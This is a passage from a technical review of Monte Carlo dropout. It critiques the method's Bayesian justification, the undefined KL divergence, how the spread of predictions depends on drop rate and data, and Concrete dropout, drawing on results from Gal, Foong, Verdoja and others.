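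The formula doesn't use any measurement of the noise. If someone collects ten times as much data and keeps the same weight decay, the implied noise variance rises from 0.25 to 2.5, although the instrument hasn't changed. The weight decay term is added to an average over examples, so keeping $\lambda$ fixed as the data grow keeps the prior as influential as before, which would make sense only if each example were less informative. The formula is therefore reliable only if $\lambda$ was chosen with the noise in mind, and most people choose it for accuracy. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of the same thesis, recommends choosing $\tau$, $l$ and the drop rate by their effect on the log-likelihood of held-out data.

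The formula also depends on conventions that are easy to miss. It assumes half the squared error, so the 2 disappears if the software uses the full squared error. It also assumes unscaled dropout, but most software now divides surviving activations by $k$, in which case the same algebra moves $k$ to the denominator. Without weight decay, the formula gives infinite precision for any fixed $l$, and the noise must be estimated some other way.

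### What the Gaussian process claim means

Gal and Ghahramani describe a dropout network as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A covariance function sets how closely the values at two inputs are related. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such process into the next.

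The link to neural networks comes from choosing a covariance function that is an average over infinitely many random hidden units. Gal and Ghahramani replace this with an average over as many random units as the layer contains, which turns the process into a finite network with normal priors on its weights. For layers after the first, they choose a different covariance function and approximate its integral with a single random draw. They then apply variational inference to the finite network.

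The word "approximation" therefore covers two gaps, one between the Gaussian process and the finite network, and another between the network's posterior and the dropout distribution. Gal and Ghahramani give no bound on the size of either. In a 2015 workshop poster, they went further and wrote that dropout networks "are identical to variational inference in Gaussian processes", which is too strong unless the reader already knows about both gaps. Their appendix also offers a simpler interpretation without a Gaussian process, in which dropout is variational inference in an ordinary Bayesian neural network. The objections apply to both interpretations because the approximating distribution is the same.

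The appendix also says that the resulting uncertainty is not calibrated. A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on its covariance function, which here follows from the network's activation function and prior, so a standard deviation of 5 might be the largest in one model's test set and the smallest in another's. Even a perfect derivation would not guarantee that a 90% interval contains the answer 90% of the time.

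### A finite set of points

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the method is essentially non-Bayesian. Its main objection is to the shape of $q$. Suppose a model has two weights and training gives (3, 2). Dropout can then sample only (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). If the posterior is concentrated around (3, 2), the other three points may lie where it is close to zero. If the posterior instead has two separate regions of high probability, dropout cannot put points in both, because the one trained weight vector determines all four points.

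Their test used a regression with ten weights, each controlling a bump at a different position along a line. They drew the true weights at random, generated noisy observations and trained the model with dropout. Each of the ten dropout masks was either on or off, so the approximate posterior contained only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of weights. None matched the true weights, which therefore had probability zero under the approximation. The exact posterior for this model has a known formula, and its divergence from the dropout distribution was infinite. Several normal approximations had divergences between 0.84 and 4.25.

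These results are correct but less damaging than they sound. A normal distribution also gives probability zero to any single weight vector. The relevant difference is that it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true weights, while dropout leaves a gap around them. An ordinary point estimate had the same infinite divergence in the test, as would any finite collection of trained networks, so the divergence can't be used to tell a good set of points from a bad one. Le Folgoc and colleagues also measured the divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation, whereas variational inference minimises the divergence in the opposite direction.

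The location of the points is a more serious problem. Suppose someone measures an unknown quantity $w$ 99 times, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the measurements average 2. With a standard normal prior, the exact posterior is normal with mean 1.98 and standard deviation 0.1. At $k = 0.8$, the formulas that *Deep Insights* derives for dropout in linear regression instead give a probability of 0.8 that $w$ is 1.98 and 0.2 that it is zero. This distribution has a standard deviation of 0.79, all of which comes from the possibility of zero, which the measurements have excluded.

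A single weight is the worst case for dropout. In the ten-weight model, too, dropping one weight removes a bump that no other weight can replace. A wide network has many units that do similar work, and training with masks encourages it to predict well without any one of them, so its thinned versions can all fit the data reasonably well. Similarly, Gal advises using large models to estimate uncertainty because they have more ways to explain the same data. The small examples therefore show that $q$ can be badly wrong, but not how wrong it is in a network with thousands of units.

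Gal and Ghahramani point out that their distribution has many peaks, which could be an advantage, since a real network's posterior has many peaks too. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the posterior's peaks as basins separated by weight settings that fit poorly, and says that common variational methods cover only one basin and so underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Dropout's many peaks don't solve this problem, because they are all versions of one trained set of weights with some columns removed, and so can't represent a solution that uses the units in a different way.

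### An undefined divergence

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) argues that the objective itself is undefined. Ghahramani also co-wrote the original derivation. The KL divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities, so it is defined only if every set with probability zero under the second also has probability zero under the first. A normal prior gives any finite set of points probability zero, but the dropout distribution puts all its probability on one such set. The penalty in the lower bound is therefore undefined, and so is the divergence from the posterior that the procedure is supposed to minimise.

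Gal and Ghahramani had noticed the difficulty, which is why they used narrow normal distributions instead of points. The divergence is then finite for every positive $\sigma$, but it tends to infinity as $\sigma$ shrinks. They suggest setting $\sigma = 10^{-33}$, which makes the noise so small that a computer effectively stores it as zero. They argue that the enormous term doesn't depend on $M$, so it doesn't affect which weights training selects.

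That argument works for training, but the resulting bound on the evidence is too loose to be used to compare models. At $\sigma = 10^{-33}$ the penalty is about 76 nats per weight, or nearly 100 million nats for the digit classifier with 1.3 million weights. Guessing all 60,000 training labels at random would give a total log loss of only about 138,000 nats. *Deep Insights* acknowledges that maximising the bound over the length-scale would favour a very large $l$, and that with a small enough $\sigma$ the model would ignore the data completely.

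The same chapter proposes another repair, which restricts the prior to the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent. Both distributions are then defined on the same set, so the divergence is defined. Its derivatives with respect to $M$ and the drop rate are the same as before, and $\sigma$ no longer appears. But the divergence still includes a constant that depends on the spacing between the numbers and grows without limit as the spacing shrinks.

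Hron and colleagues proved that the two repairs lead to the same place. If one subtracts the part that tends to infinity, which doesn't depend on the weights being trained, both divergences converge to

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln \frac{q(w)}{P(w)}\right]$$

where $q(w)$ is the probability of a point and $P(w)$ is the prior's density there. They call this the quasi-KL divergence. For dropout with a normal prior, its only term that depends on $M$ is $\frac{kl^2}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2$, so minimising it means applying weight decay as before. This gives the original training procedure a well-defined objective, without Gal's assumptions about wide layers and random columns. In a simple case where the right answer is fairly clear, approximating a normal distribution by one confined to fewer dimensions, the quasi-KL divergence also behaves sensibly and selects the directions with the most variance.

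The repair doesn't restore all the usual properties of variational inference. The quasi-KL divergence can be negative, so a small value doesn't mean that two distributions are close. The objective is also no longer a lower bound on the log evidence, which Hron and colleagues suggest may be why people have to choose prior settings by trial and error on validation data. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

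In an experiment in *Deep Insights*, Gal and van der Wilk trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units at various drop rates and compared the lower bound with the log-likelihood on test data. With $\tau$ set to 20 or 50, the drop rates with higher bounds also had higher test log-likelihoods. With $\tau$ set to 10, a drop rate of 0.5 had a higher bound than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. The chapter's possible explanations include a loose bound, an unsuitable prior and too little data for the size of the model. With a thousand times as much data, the two measures agreed at $\tau = 10$.

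Hron and colleagues make a stronger objection to variational Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies activations by normally distributed noise and uses a different prior. Its posterior can't be normalised to a total probability of one, so there is no valid posterior for $q$ to approximate. This objection doesn't apply to Monte Carlo dropout with a normal prior, whose posterior is well defined.

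### Does the shape of the weight posterior matter?

Defenders of the method can argue that the weight posterior matters only for the predictions it gives, and that very different weight distributions can give the same predictions. For example, reordering the 800 units of a hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The exact posterior therefore contains an enormous number of equivalent copies of every solution. An approximation that covered only one copy would miss nearly all of the posterior but still give the same predictions.

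The zero-probability result also seems less serious for predictions. In Le Folgoc and colleagues' regression, the predictive distribution for a new measurement is a mixture of 1,024 normal distributions, one for each mask, with the measurement noise as their spread. This mixture gives every possible value a positive density, so it rules out no future measurement, even though the true function has probability zero.

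Some evidence supports this defence. Gal and Ghahramani report considerably better log-likelihoods and smaller prediction errors than earlier approximate Bayesian methods, which used more conventional weight distributions. On the data they tested, the shape of $q$ evidently harmed the results less than the weaknesses of those methods did.

But the defence gives up most of what the derivation was meant to provide. If the justification is that the predictions are good, it covers only the kinds of input on which someone has checked them. A good log-likelihood on familiar data, with the drop rate tuned for it, is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs. For those, it is more useful to compare dropout's predictions with those of a model whose posterior is known or well approximated. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) makes this comparison, using Gaussian processes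 and Bayesian neural networks as references.

### Dropout as an ensemble

Monte Carlo dropout can be described without Bayesian terms. Each pass uses one of the weight-sharing subnetworks defined by the dropout masks, so the passes are a random sample from an ensemble. Klein classifies the method as an ensemble technique and describes its approximation to the posterior as coarse. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) gives both the Bayesian and ensemble accounts and adds that the method "does not lead to a full Bayesian neural network".

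Interpreting Monte Carlo dropout as an ensemble avoids the mathematical objections, since an ensemble is normally a finite set of networks. It also explains why averaging the passes can improve predictions, but it does not determine how much the networks should disagree. An ensemble's spread measures epistemic uncertainty only if its members differ in the ways that the data leave open, and here the dropout masks determine how the members differ.

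These members are also unusual because they share weights. A thousand training passes through the 60,000 digit images would draw 60 million masks, a negligible fraction of the $2^{1600}$ available. Almost all the subnetworks sampled at prediction time were therefore never used in training, and they work only because their weights were trained as part of other subnetworks. Independently trained networks do not depend on one another in this way and can settle on different solutions.

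### Dropout as a sparsity prior

The masks can also be part of the model instead of part of the approximation. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth, 2018) starts from the fact that masking a unit is the same as masking its outgoing weights. If those weights have a normal prior, their product with the mask is exactly zero with probability $p$ and normally distributed with probability $k$. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior and use it to select variables, because it expresses a belief that some of them are irrelevant. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) had already made the same connection.

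This equivalence is exact and doesn't require narrow normal distributions or infinite constants. Nalisnick and colleagues use it to show that dropout training with weight decay maximises a lower bound on the posterior density of the underlying weights, with the masks averaged out. Like ordinary training, dropout training finds one best set of values for those weights and doesn't estimate the uncertainty about them.

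At prediction time, Monte Carlo dropout draws every mask from the prior, with the same drop rate as before training. In a full Bayesian treatment, the data would update the masks as well as the weights, so a unit that is essential for fitting the data would almost never be dropped, and a useless one would be dropped more often. Le Folgoc and colleagues also make this criticism. In the example with 99 measurements, a spike-and-slab prior with $p = 0.2$ gives a posterior probability of about $10^{-85}$ that $w$ is zero, but dropout still uses 0.2.

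Statisticians had already done the updating in a simpler setting, linear regression. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* describes how, more than a decade before dropout appeared, Kuo and Mallick multiplied each variable by a random zero or one, which is essentially dropout with $p = 0.5$. They wanted to find the posterior probability that each variable belonged in the model, which Monte Carlo dropout does not compute.

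*Deep Insights* contains a partial reply. Gal starts from a spike-and-slab prior and derives an approximate posterior that resembles dropout, except that each unit's drop probability depends on the size of its trained weights. He suggests that trying several drop rates and keeping the best one partly imitates this dependence. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall learn the drop rate during training instead of searching for it. They make the masks continuous so that the gradient method that trains the weights can also adjust the drop rate.

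A learned drop rate responds to the data, and Gal proves that in linear regression the best rate falls to zero as the amount of data grows. But a rate shared by all the units in a layer can't reflect which of them the data have shown to be necessary. Even a separate rate for each weight wouldn't be enough. In the example with 99 measurements, minimising Gal's objective over the drop rate as well lowers the rate to about $10^{-85}$. This removes the false possibility that $w$ is zero, but it also removes practically all of the spread, although the exact posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.1. No drop rate can express moderate uncertainty around 1.98, because the approximation allows only two values, zero and the trained value.

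## What determines the size of the spread

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate and be larger for inputs far from the data than for inputs near them. But at a fixed drop rate, the spread between dropout passes can stay the same however much data the network is trained on. Whether the spread is larger for inputs far from the data depends on the network's depth, activation function and training objective.

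### A network with no input

Ian Osband worked through a very simple case in 2016, and Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended his calculation. The network has no input, and its output is the sum of $K$ weights, each with its own mask value:

$$f = \sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j w_j$$

Training fits this output to a list of numbers with mean $\bar y$. The weights all play the same role, so Verdoja and Kyrki assume that they converge to a single value $w$. On average $Kk$ of them survive, which gives the output a mean of $Kkw$ and a variance of $Kkp\,w^2$. The expected squared distance from $\bar y$ is this variance plus the squared error of the mean:

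$$Kkp\,w^2 + (Kkw - \bar y)^2$$

It is smallest at $w = \bar y/(Kk+p)$, and the variance between passes is then

$$\frac{Kkp\,\bar y^2}{(Kk+p)^2}$$

With $K = 500$ and $\bar y = 10$, the formula gives 0.050 at a drop rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a drop rate of 0.5. It depends on the drop rate, the number of weights and the mean of the targets, but not on the number of targets or their scatter, which determine how precisely the mean can be known.

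For comparison, the average of $n$ independent measurements with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. With 3,200 measurements and $\sigma = 1$, this variance is about 0.0003, so the dropout variance of 0.050 is 160 times too large. With 10 measurements and $\sigma = 10$, the variance of the average is 10, so the dropout variance is 200 times too small.

Verdoja and Kyrki tested the formula by training such networks on two sets of 3,200 numbers, both with a mean of 10. The standard deviation was 1 in the first set and 10 in the second. Over a million passes per network, the variance at a drop rate of 0.2 was 0.058 for the first set and 0.076 for the second. At a drop rate of 0.5, it was 0.214 and 0.249. The tenfold increase in standard deviation raised the variance between passes by only 31% and 16%, while $\sigma^2/n$ rose by a factor of 100.

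Unequal weights are a more likely cause of the differences from the predicted values than sampling noise, which is the paper's explanation. All four measurements are too high, and a million passes should determine the variance to well within 1%. The exact variance is $kp\sum_j w_j^2$, which, for a given sum of weights, is smallest when all the weights are equal. Noisier targets would probably leave more random variation in the trained weights, and the excess is larger for the noisier set.

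The standard deviation between passes is also proportional to the mean of the targets. If the 500 weights are trained to predict a temperature of 20 degrees Celsius at a drop rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.45 degrees. With the same temperature recorded in kelvins, the targets average 293 and the standard deviation becomes 6.5 kelvins, although the data contain the same information.

Most real networks avoid this extreme because their output layer adds a constant that dropout does not mask. Verdoja and Kyrki also trained a small non-linear network with one input on 32,000 noisy examples of a function that always equals 0.5. With a constant in the last layer, training reduced the weights to zero and stored 0.5 in the constant, which removed the spread. Zero spread is nearly right for 32,000 examples, but the same solution would minimise the loss with only ten. Without the constant,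 the spread was the same for every input and larger at the higher drop rate. When they trained networks without the constant on noise-free functions that varied with the input, the spread rose and fell with the size of the output.

The calculation leaves out weight decay, but adding it makes little difference. In the Bayesian derivation, weight decay weakens as data accumulate, so the weights and the spread would grow slightly. The calculation also leaves out the input, which matters more. A network without an input can't be more uncertain about some inputs than others, so this example is only about the amount of data.

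### Training on the same data twice

The same problem occurs in networks of any architecture. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, at a fixed drop rate, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises an average over examples and masks, which does not change when every example appears twice, so the same weights remain optimal and the spread stays the same. A Bayesian who counted the copies as independent observations would become more certain. In the measurement example, the variance $\sigma^2/n$ would halve.

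Osband and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived, since new data are rarely exact copies of old data. New examples can change both the trained function and the spread. But as the data accumulate, the loss approaches its average over the whole distribution of examples, and the best weights approach a limit too. At a fixed drop rate, some spread usually remains at that limit.

At a fixed drop rate, training can reduce the spread only by changing the weights. Gal and colleagues note that larger weights produce a larger spread and that only zero weights would eliminate it. Because the weights also have to fit the data, training ends in a compromise between accuracy and low variance. They describe this as a degeneracy in how the model represents uncertainty.

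### Between two clusters of data

Suppose the training inputs form two well-separated clusters. A good uncertainty score would be low in both clusters and higher between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that Monte Carlo dropout can't produce this pattern in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs. In such a network, the variance between passes is a convex function of the input, so along a straight line between the clusters it can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends.

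The proof is short. Without dropout on the inputs, the hidden activations $h_j(x)$ are the same on every pass, so the earlier formula for a weighted sum of masked activations applies exactly:

$$\text{variance at } x = \frac{p}{k}\sum_j w_j^2\, h_j(x)^2$$

Each $h_j(x)$ is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other. Its square is flat and then curves upwards, so it is convex, and a sum of such squares with positive coefficients is also convex. A bump between the clusters would require negative terms in the sum, such as those from negatively correlated masks, but independent masks produce none.

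For example, a network with two hidden units whose activations are $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, output weights of 1 and a drop rate of 0.2 has an output variance of $0.25x^2$. If the data lie in two clusters around −1 and 1, the variance is 0.25 at the centre of each cluster and zero halfway between them, where there are no data.

The theorem doesn't depend on the data, the prior or the optimiser, so better training can't help. To illustrate this, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units directly to match a target variance with a bump in the middle. The fitted variance was almost constant, too low in the middle and too high further out.

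Exact Bayesian inference in ordinary linear regression also gives a convex variance, so convexity alone doesn't show that an approximation is at fault. Foong and colleagues therefore had to show that the exact posterior of the same neural network behaves differently. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with two references on two clusters of points in a plane. One reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that can come close to the exact posterior. The other was the Gaussian process that a Bayesian network becomes when its layer is infinitely wide. The references agreed almost perfectly, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Monte Carlo dropout was no more uncertain between the clusters than near the data. The fault therefore lies in the approximation rather than in the Bayesian model.

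### What happens in deeper networks

A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers and enough units can match any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance as closely as desired, over any closed and bounded range of inputs. This holds for every drop rate strictly between 0 and 1.

For example, the first layer can build an activation $s(x)$ in the second layer that is high between the clusters and low elsewhere. If two second-layer units share this activation and have output weights of 1 and −1, their contributions to the mean cancel, but their variances add up to $2\,(p/k)\,s(x)^2$, which is largest between the clusters. The rest of the network can provide the mean with very little variance by spreading it over many units. In the no-input calculation, the standard deviation relative to the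 mean was about $\sqrt{p/(kK)}$, which tends to zero as $K$ grows.

The universality result doesn't apply to networks with dropout on their inputs. A network with a single input and a drop rate of 0.2 receives zero on a fifth of its passes, whatever the true input is. If its average predictions over all passes are 0 for one input and 10 for another, its average prediction on the passes that receive zero must be at least 5 away from one of them, so at least one of the two standard deviations is 2.2 or more. Adding layers can't lower this minimum, because they don't receive the true input on those passes either.

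Even without dropout on the inputs, training may not find a network with the right variance. Foong and colleagues trained networks of several depths on the two clusters and compared the spread with the standard deviation of the matching Gaussian process at 300 points along a line through both clusters. Monte Carlo dropout was often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Extra layers didn't fix this. In another experiment, they started from approximate posteriors whose mean and variance already had the right shape, but the extra uncertainty between the clusters disappeared when they continued training with the usual variational objective.

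The squared error averaged over dropout masks equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance between passes. Training therefore lowers the spread at the training inputs. With a fixed drop rate, the only other term in the loss is weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Neither term rewards a large spread where there are no data, so the spread there is a side effect of fitting the training data and shrinking the weights.

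Foong and colleagues also tested whether this matters for active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. They used a ship-engine dataset of 11,934 examples, each with 14 inputs. Each model started with five random examples, then added the example with the highest variance and repeated this step until it had added 50. The table shows the root mean squared error on test data. Always predicting the average would score about 1.

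| Model | Hidden layers | Chosen by variance | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by dropout variance was about three times worse than choosing at random. The method kept picking examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall. This seems to reflect the method's insensitivity to extra data more than its failure to show higher uncertainty between clusters. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the table shows how badly the method can do but gives little evidence of how often it does so.

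### A gap in the training data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran a similar test on a network with two hidden layers, a case the convexity theorem doesn't cover. They generated data from a wavy function of one input between −1.3 and 1.3, left out the inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, and trained on 15, 50 or 150 points. The dropout network had 32 ReLU units in each hidden layer and a drop rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

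The 95% intervals of both Bayesian models widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened the dropout interval by about the same amount inside and outside the gap. In a version with two inputs, the training data surrounded a hole in which the true function oscillated. The dropout network made large errors in the hole, but its spread there was the same as elsewhere.

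Different random starting weights changed the dropout network's average prediction, but its spread stayed about equally flat. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions of networks with different starting weights, the combined interval widened in the gap in the training data, much as in the Bayesian models. This happened because the networks' predictions were similar near the data but diverged elsewhere. Pooling networks trained without dropout gave the closest match to the Bayesian models, so the dropout masks probably contributed little to the improvement.

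The experiment has several limitations. It used only one drop rate, so it can't show whether another would have done better. The networks were small, although Gal recommends large ones for estimating uncertainty. The dropout network used ReLU and the Bayesian network used tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, so the two differed in more than the method of inference. The Gaussian process is also not a neutral benchmark. *Deep Insights* points out that choosing its covariance function, the squared exponential, already expresses a belief that uncertainty increases far from the data. Still, a two-layer network can represent a wider interval in the gap, and these networks did not learn to do so, which agrees with what Foong and colleagues found.

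### Far from the data

Gal and Ghahramani got a more encouraging result when they extrapolated carbon dioxide concentrations measured at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements, then used them to predict concentrations well beyond the end of the record. No model continued the seasonal cycle correctly, and a deterministic pass gave a senseless value with no sign that it was unreliable. With ReLU units, the spread between dropout passes increased with distance from the data, which did indicate that the predictions were unreliable. With tanh units, the spread stayed bounded, and they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread easier to see.

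The variance formula for one hidden layer explains this difference. Far from the origin in any direction, ReLU activations grow in proportion to distance, and so does the standard deviation between passes. In the two-unit example, the standard deviation is $0.5|x|$, which is 0.5 at $x = 1$ and 5 at $x = 10$. Tanh activations never exceed 1 in size, so the variance can't exceed $\frac{p}{k}\sum_j w_j^2$.

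A bounded spread can be reasonable, since the uncertainty of a Gaussian process with a squared exponential covariance also levels off. With ReLU, the spread grows with distance from the origin, where all the inputs are zero, rather than with distance from the data. It would grow in the same way if the data lay elsewhere and training had produced the same weights. Centring the data, as Gal and Ghahramani did, puts the origin in the middle of the data, so inputs far from the origin are also far from the data, but this doesn't help with a gap in the middle.

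In the same experiment, tanh networks with drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different spreads early in training but almost identical ones at the end. Gal and Ghahramani took this as a sign that the spread was converging to the uncertainty of the underlying Gaussian process, but two drop rates on one small dataset are weak evidence for that. Verdoja and Kyrki, by contrast, found a larger spread at higher drop rates. Both results are possible because weights can adapt to the drop rate and partly compensate for it. Verdoja and Kyrki's networks were less able to do this because they lacked a constant in the last layer.

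In a classifier, the spread of the predicted probabilities doesn't necessarily grow with distance from the data. Each mask gives its own thinned ReLU network, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to each. Suppose five masks give class A logit leads of $1.6x$, $1.8x$, $2x$, $2.2x$ and $2.4x$ over class B at input $x$. At $x = 1$, the probabilities of A range from 0.83 to 0.92. At $x = 5$, the leads are spread five times as widely, but every probability is above 0.999, so the passes almost agree. Far from the data, the passes disagree substantially only if different masks favour different classes.

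Gal and Ghahramani gradually rotated an image of a 1 and ran 100 dropout passes on each of 12 versions. As the rotation increased, the network's prediction changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the two images it classified as a 5, the scores varied so much between passes that the ranges for different digits overlapped.

### Fitting the drop rate

If the spread depends so heavily on the drop rate, an obvious remedy is to choose the rate to suit the data. In the no-input network, the variance between passes is approximately $p\,\bar y^2/(kK)$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/n$ gives

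$$\frac{p}{k} \approx \frac{K\sigma^2}{n\,\bar y^2}$$

For 500 weights and 3,200 measurements with a mean of 10, the right drop rate is about 0.0016 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.14 if the standard deviation is 10. This rate falls as measurements accumulate, so using it restores the spread's dependence on the amount of data.

Nobody knows the best drop rate for a real network in advance. The usual method is grid search, training a network at each of several drop rates and keeping the one with the highest log-likelihood on held-out data. Even a low rate can improve the log-likelihood. On the Boston house-price data, Gal and Ghahramani used very low drop rates in networks of only 50 hidden units and obtained a test log-likelihood of −2.46, compared with −2.59 without dropout.

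Grid search takes much more computation when each layer has its own dropout rate, because each combination of rates needs a separate training run. Five candidate rates in each of four layers require 625 runs. Grid search is even less practical when data keep arriving, because the best rate changes. Concrete dropout, a method from Gal and colleagues, avoids the search by adjusting the rates during training.

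To do this, it needs a loss that doesn't simply reward the lowest possible rate. In the variational derivation, the penalty for each layer contains a term that depends only on the drop rate, and ordinary dropout can ignore it because the rate is fixed. For a layer that receives $K$ masked inputs, with $N$ training examples, the penalty per example is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{k\,l^2}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2 - K\,H(p)\right), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - k\ln k$$

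$H(p)$ is the entropy of a single mask value, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. This term pushes the drop rate towards 0.5, while the need to fit the data generally pushes it towards zero. The balance depends on $K/N$, the ratio of masked inputs to training examples. With 1,000 masked inputs and 1,000 examples, a drop rate of 0.5 lowers this part of the loss by 0.19 per example compared with a rate of 0.2. With 100,000 examples, the difference is only 0.0019, so fitting the data matters much more. A wider layer increases $K$ and so favours a higher rate.

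The remaining difficulty is that gradient methods need the loss to change smoothly with $p$. An ordinary mask is a jump. The computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and drops the unit if $u$ is greater than $k$, so a tiny change in $p$ either has no effect on the mask or flips it entirely. Concrete dropout replaces the jump with a steep curve:

$$\tilde r = 1 - \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\Big)\right)$$

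The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $t$, called the temperature, controls its steepness. Gal and colleagues use $t = 0.1$. At $p = 0.2$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a mask value of almost exactly 1, $u = 0.75$ gives 0.95, and $u = 0.85$ gives 0.03. Raising $p$ to 0.21 lowers the value at $u = 0.75$ from 0.95 to 0.91. The optimiser uses small changes like this to determine which way to adjust $p$.

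In experiments, the fitted dropout rates changed in the expected directions. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on a noisy straight line. The rates were near 0.5 with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread also fell. On MNIST, the rates fell with more training images and, after the first layer, rose with the width of the network. On small regression datasets, the rate for the inputs fell to almost zero, which makes sense because input dropout forces a large spread on the network's predictions.

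The spread can shrink as data is added but still shrink too slowly. In the *Deep Insights* version of the straight-line experiment, the plotted standard deviation between passes never falls below 0.5, even with 10,000 examples. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error of an ordinary straight-line fit would be about 0.01 in the middle of the data. A flexible network should be less certain than that, but hardly fifty times less. Osband and colleagues note that Concrete dropout has no guarantee of how quickly it converges or how close it gets to exact inference.

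Concrete dropout had a mixed effect on measured performance. On nine small regression datasets, its test log-likelihood was higher than that of hand-tuned dropout on four and lower on five, after a final re-estimation of the noise level. Before that step, it was worse on eight of the nine, so an accurate noise term mattered at least as much as the drop rate. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, Concrete dropout improved calibration and raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.2% to 67.4%. The clearest benefit there was avoiding a search for the drop rate, since the original network already had a hand-tuned rate of 0.2.

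Fitting the drop rate can correct the overall size of the spread, but has much less effect on where the spread is large. In a network with one hidden layer and fixed weights, changing the rate multiplies the variance by the same factor for every input. If the spread is too small in a gap between training data, a higher rate increases it there and at the data in the same proportion. Retraining the weights can't make the spread peak in the gap either, because the convexity theorem holds at every drop rate.

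Deeper networks have more flexibility in the size of the spread, but the fitting procedure does little to encourage its use. Grid search normally evaluates dropout rates on held-out inputs that resemble the training data, and Concrete dropout fits its rates to the training examples. In the straight-line experiment, Gal and colleagues also measured the spread on test inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

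## How masks change activations and embeddings

Dropout passes give different outputs because each mask changes the activations of a hidden layer, and those changes carry through the later layers. This variation disappears when dropout is off. Training with dropout also changes the weights, and the resulting features remain with or without a mask.

### One masked layer

The earlier formula for the variance of a masked activation, $h_j^2\,p/k$, applies to a single fixed input. Activations also differ between inputs. Suppose that, across inputs, a unit without a mask has mean $c$ and variance $v$, so its average squared activation is $c^2 + v$. With masks, the unit survives with probability $k$, and its square is then $1/k^2$ times as large, so the average square becomes $(c^2+v)/k$. Subtracting the squared mean, which masks don't change, gives

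$$\text{variance with masks} = \frac{c^2 + v}{k} - c^2$$

If a unit's activation has mean $c = 1$ and variance $v = 1$, dropout raises the variance to 1.22 at a drop rate of 0.1 and to 3 at a drop rate of 0.5. The increase is larger for a unit with a high mean. If $c = 3$ and $v = 1$, a drop rate of 0.5 raises the variance to 11, because the mask switches a nearly constant activation between zero and twice its value.

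For a whole embedding $h$, the masks multiply the average squared length by $1/k$:

$$\text{average of } \lVert \tilde h\rVert^2 = \sum_j k\,\frac{h_j^2}{k^2} = \frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{k}$$

The dot product of the masked embedding with the original is still $\lVert h\rVert^2$ on average, and so is the dot product of two copies with independent masks. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In a wide layer, where lengths and dot products stay close to their averages, this gives

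$$\cos(\tilde h, h) \approx \frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert \cdot \lVert h\rVert/\sqrt{k}} = \sqrt{k}, \qquad \cos(\tilde h, \tilde h') \approx \frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2/k} = k$$

| | Drop rate 0.1 | Drop rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length, relative to the unmasked embedding | 1.11 | 2 |
| Cosine between masked and unmasked copies | 0.95 (18°) | 0.71 (45°) |
| Cosine between two masked copies | 0.90 (26°) | 0.50 (60°) |

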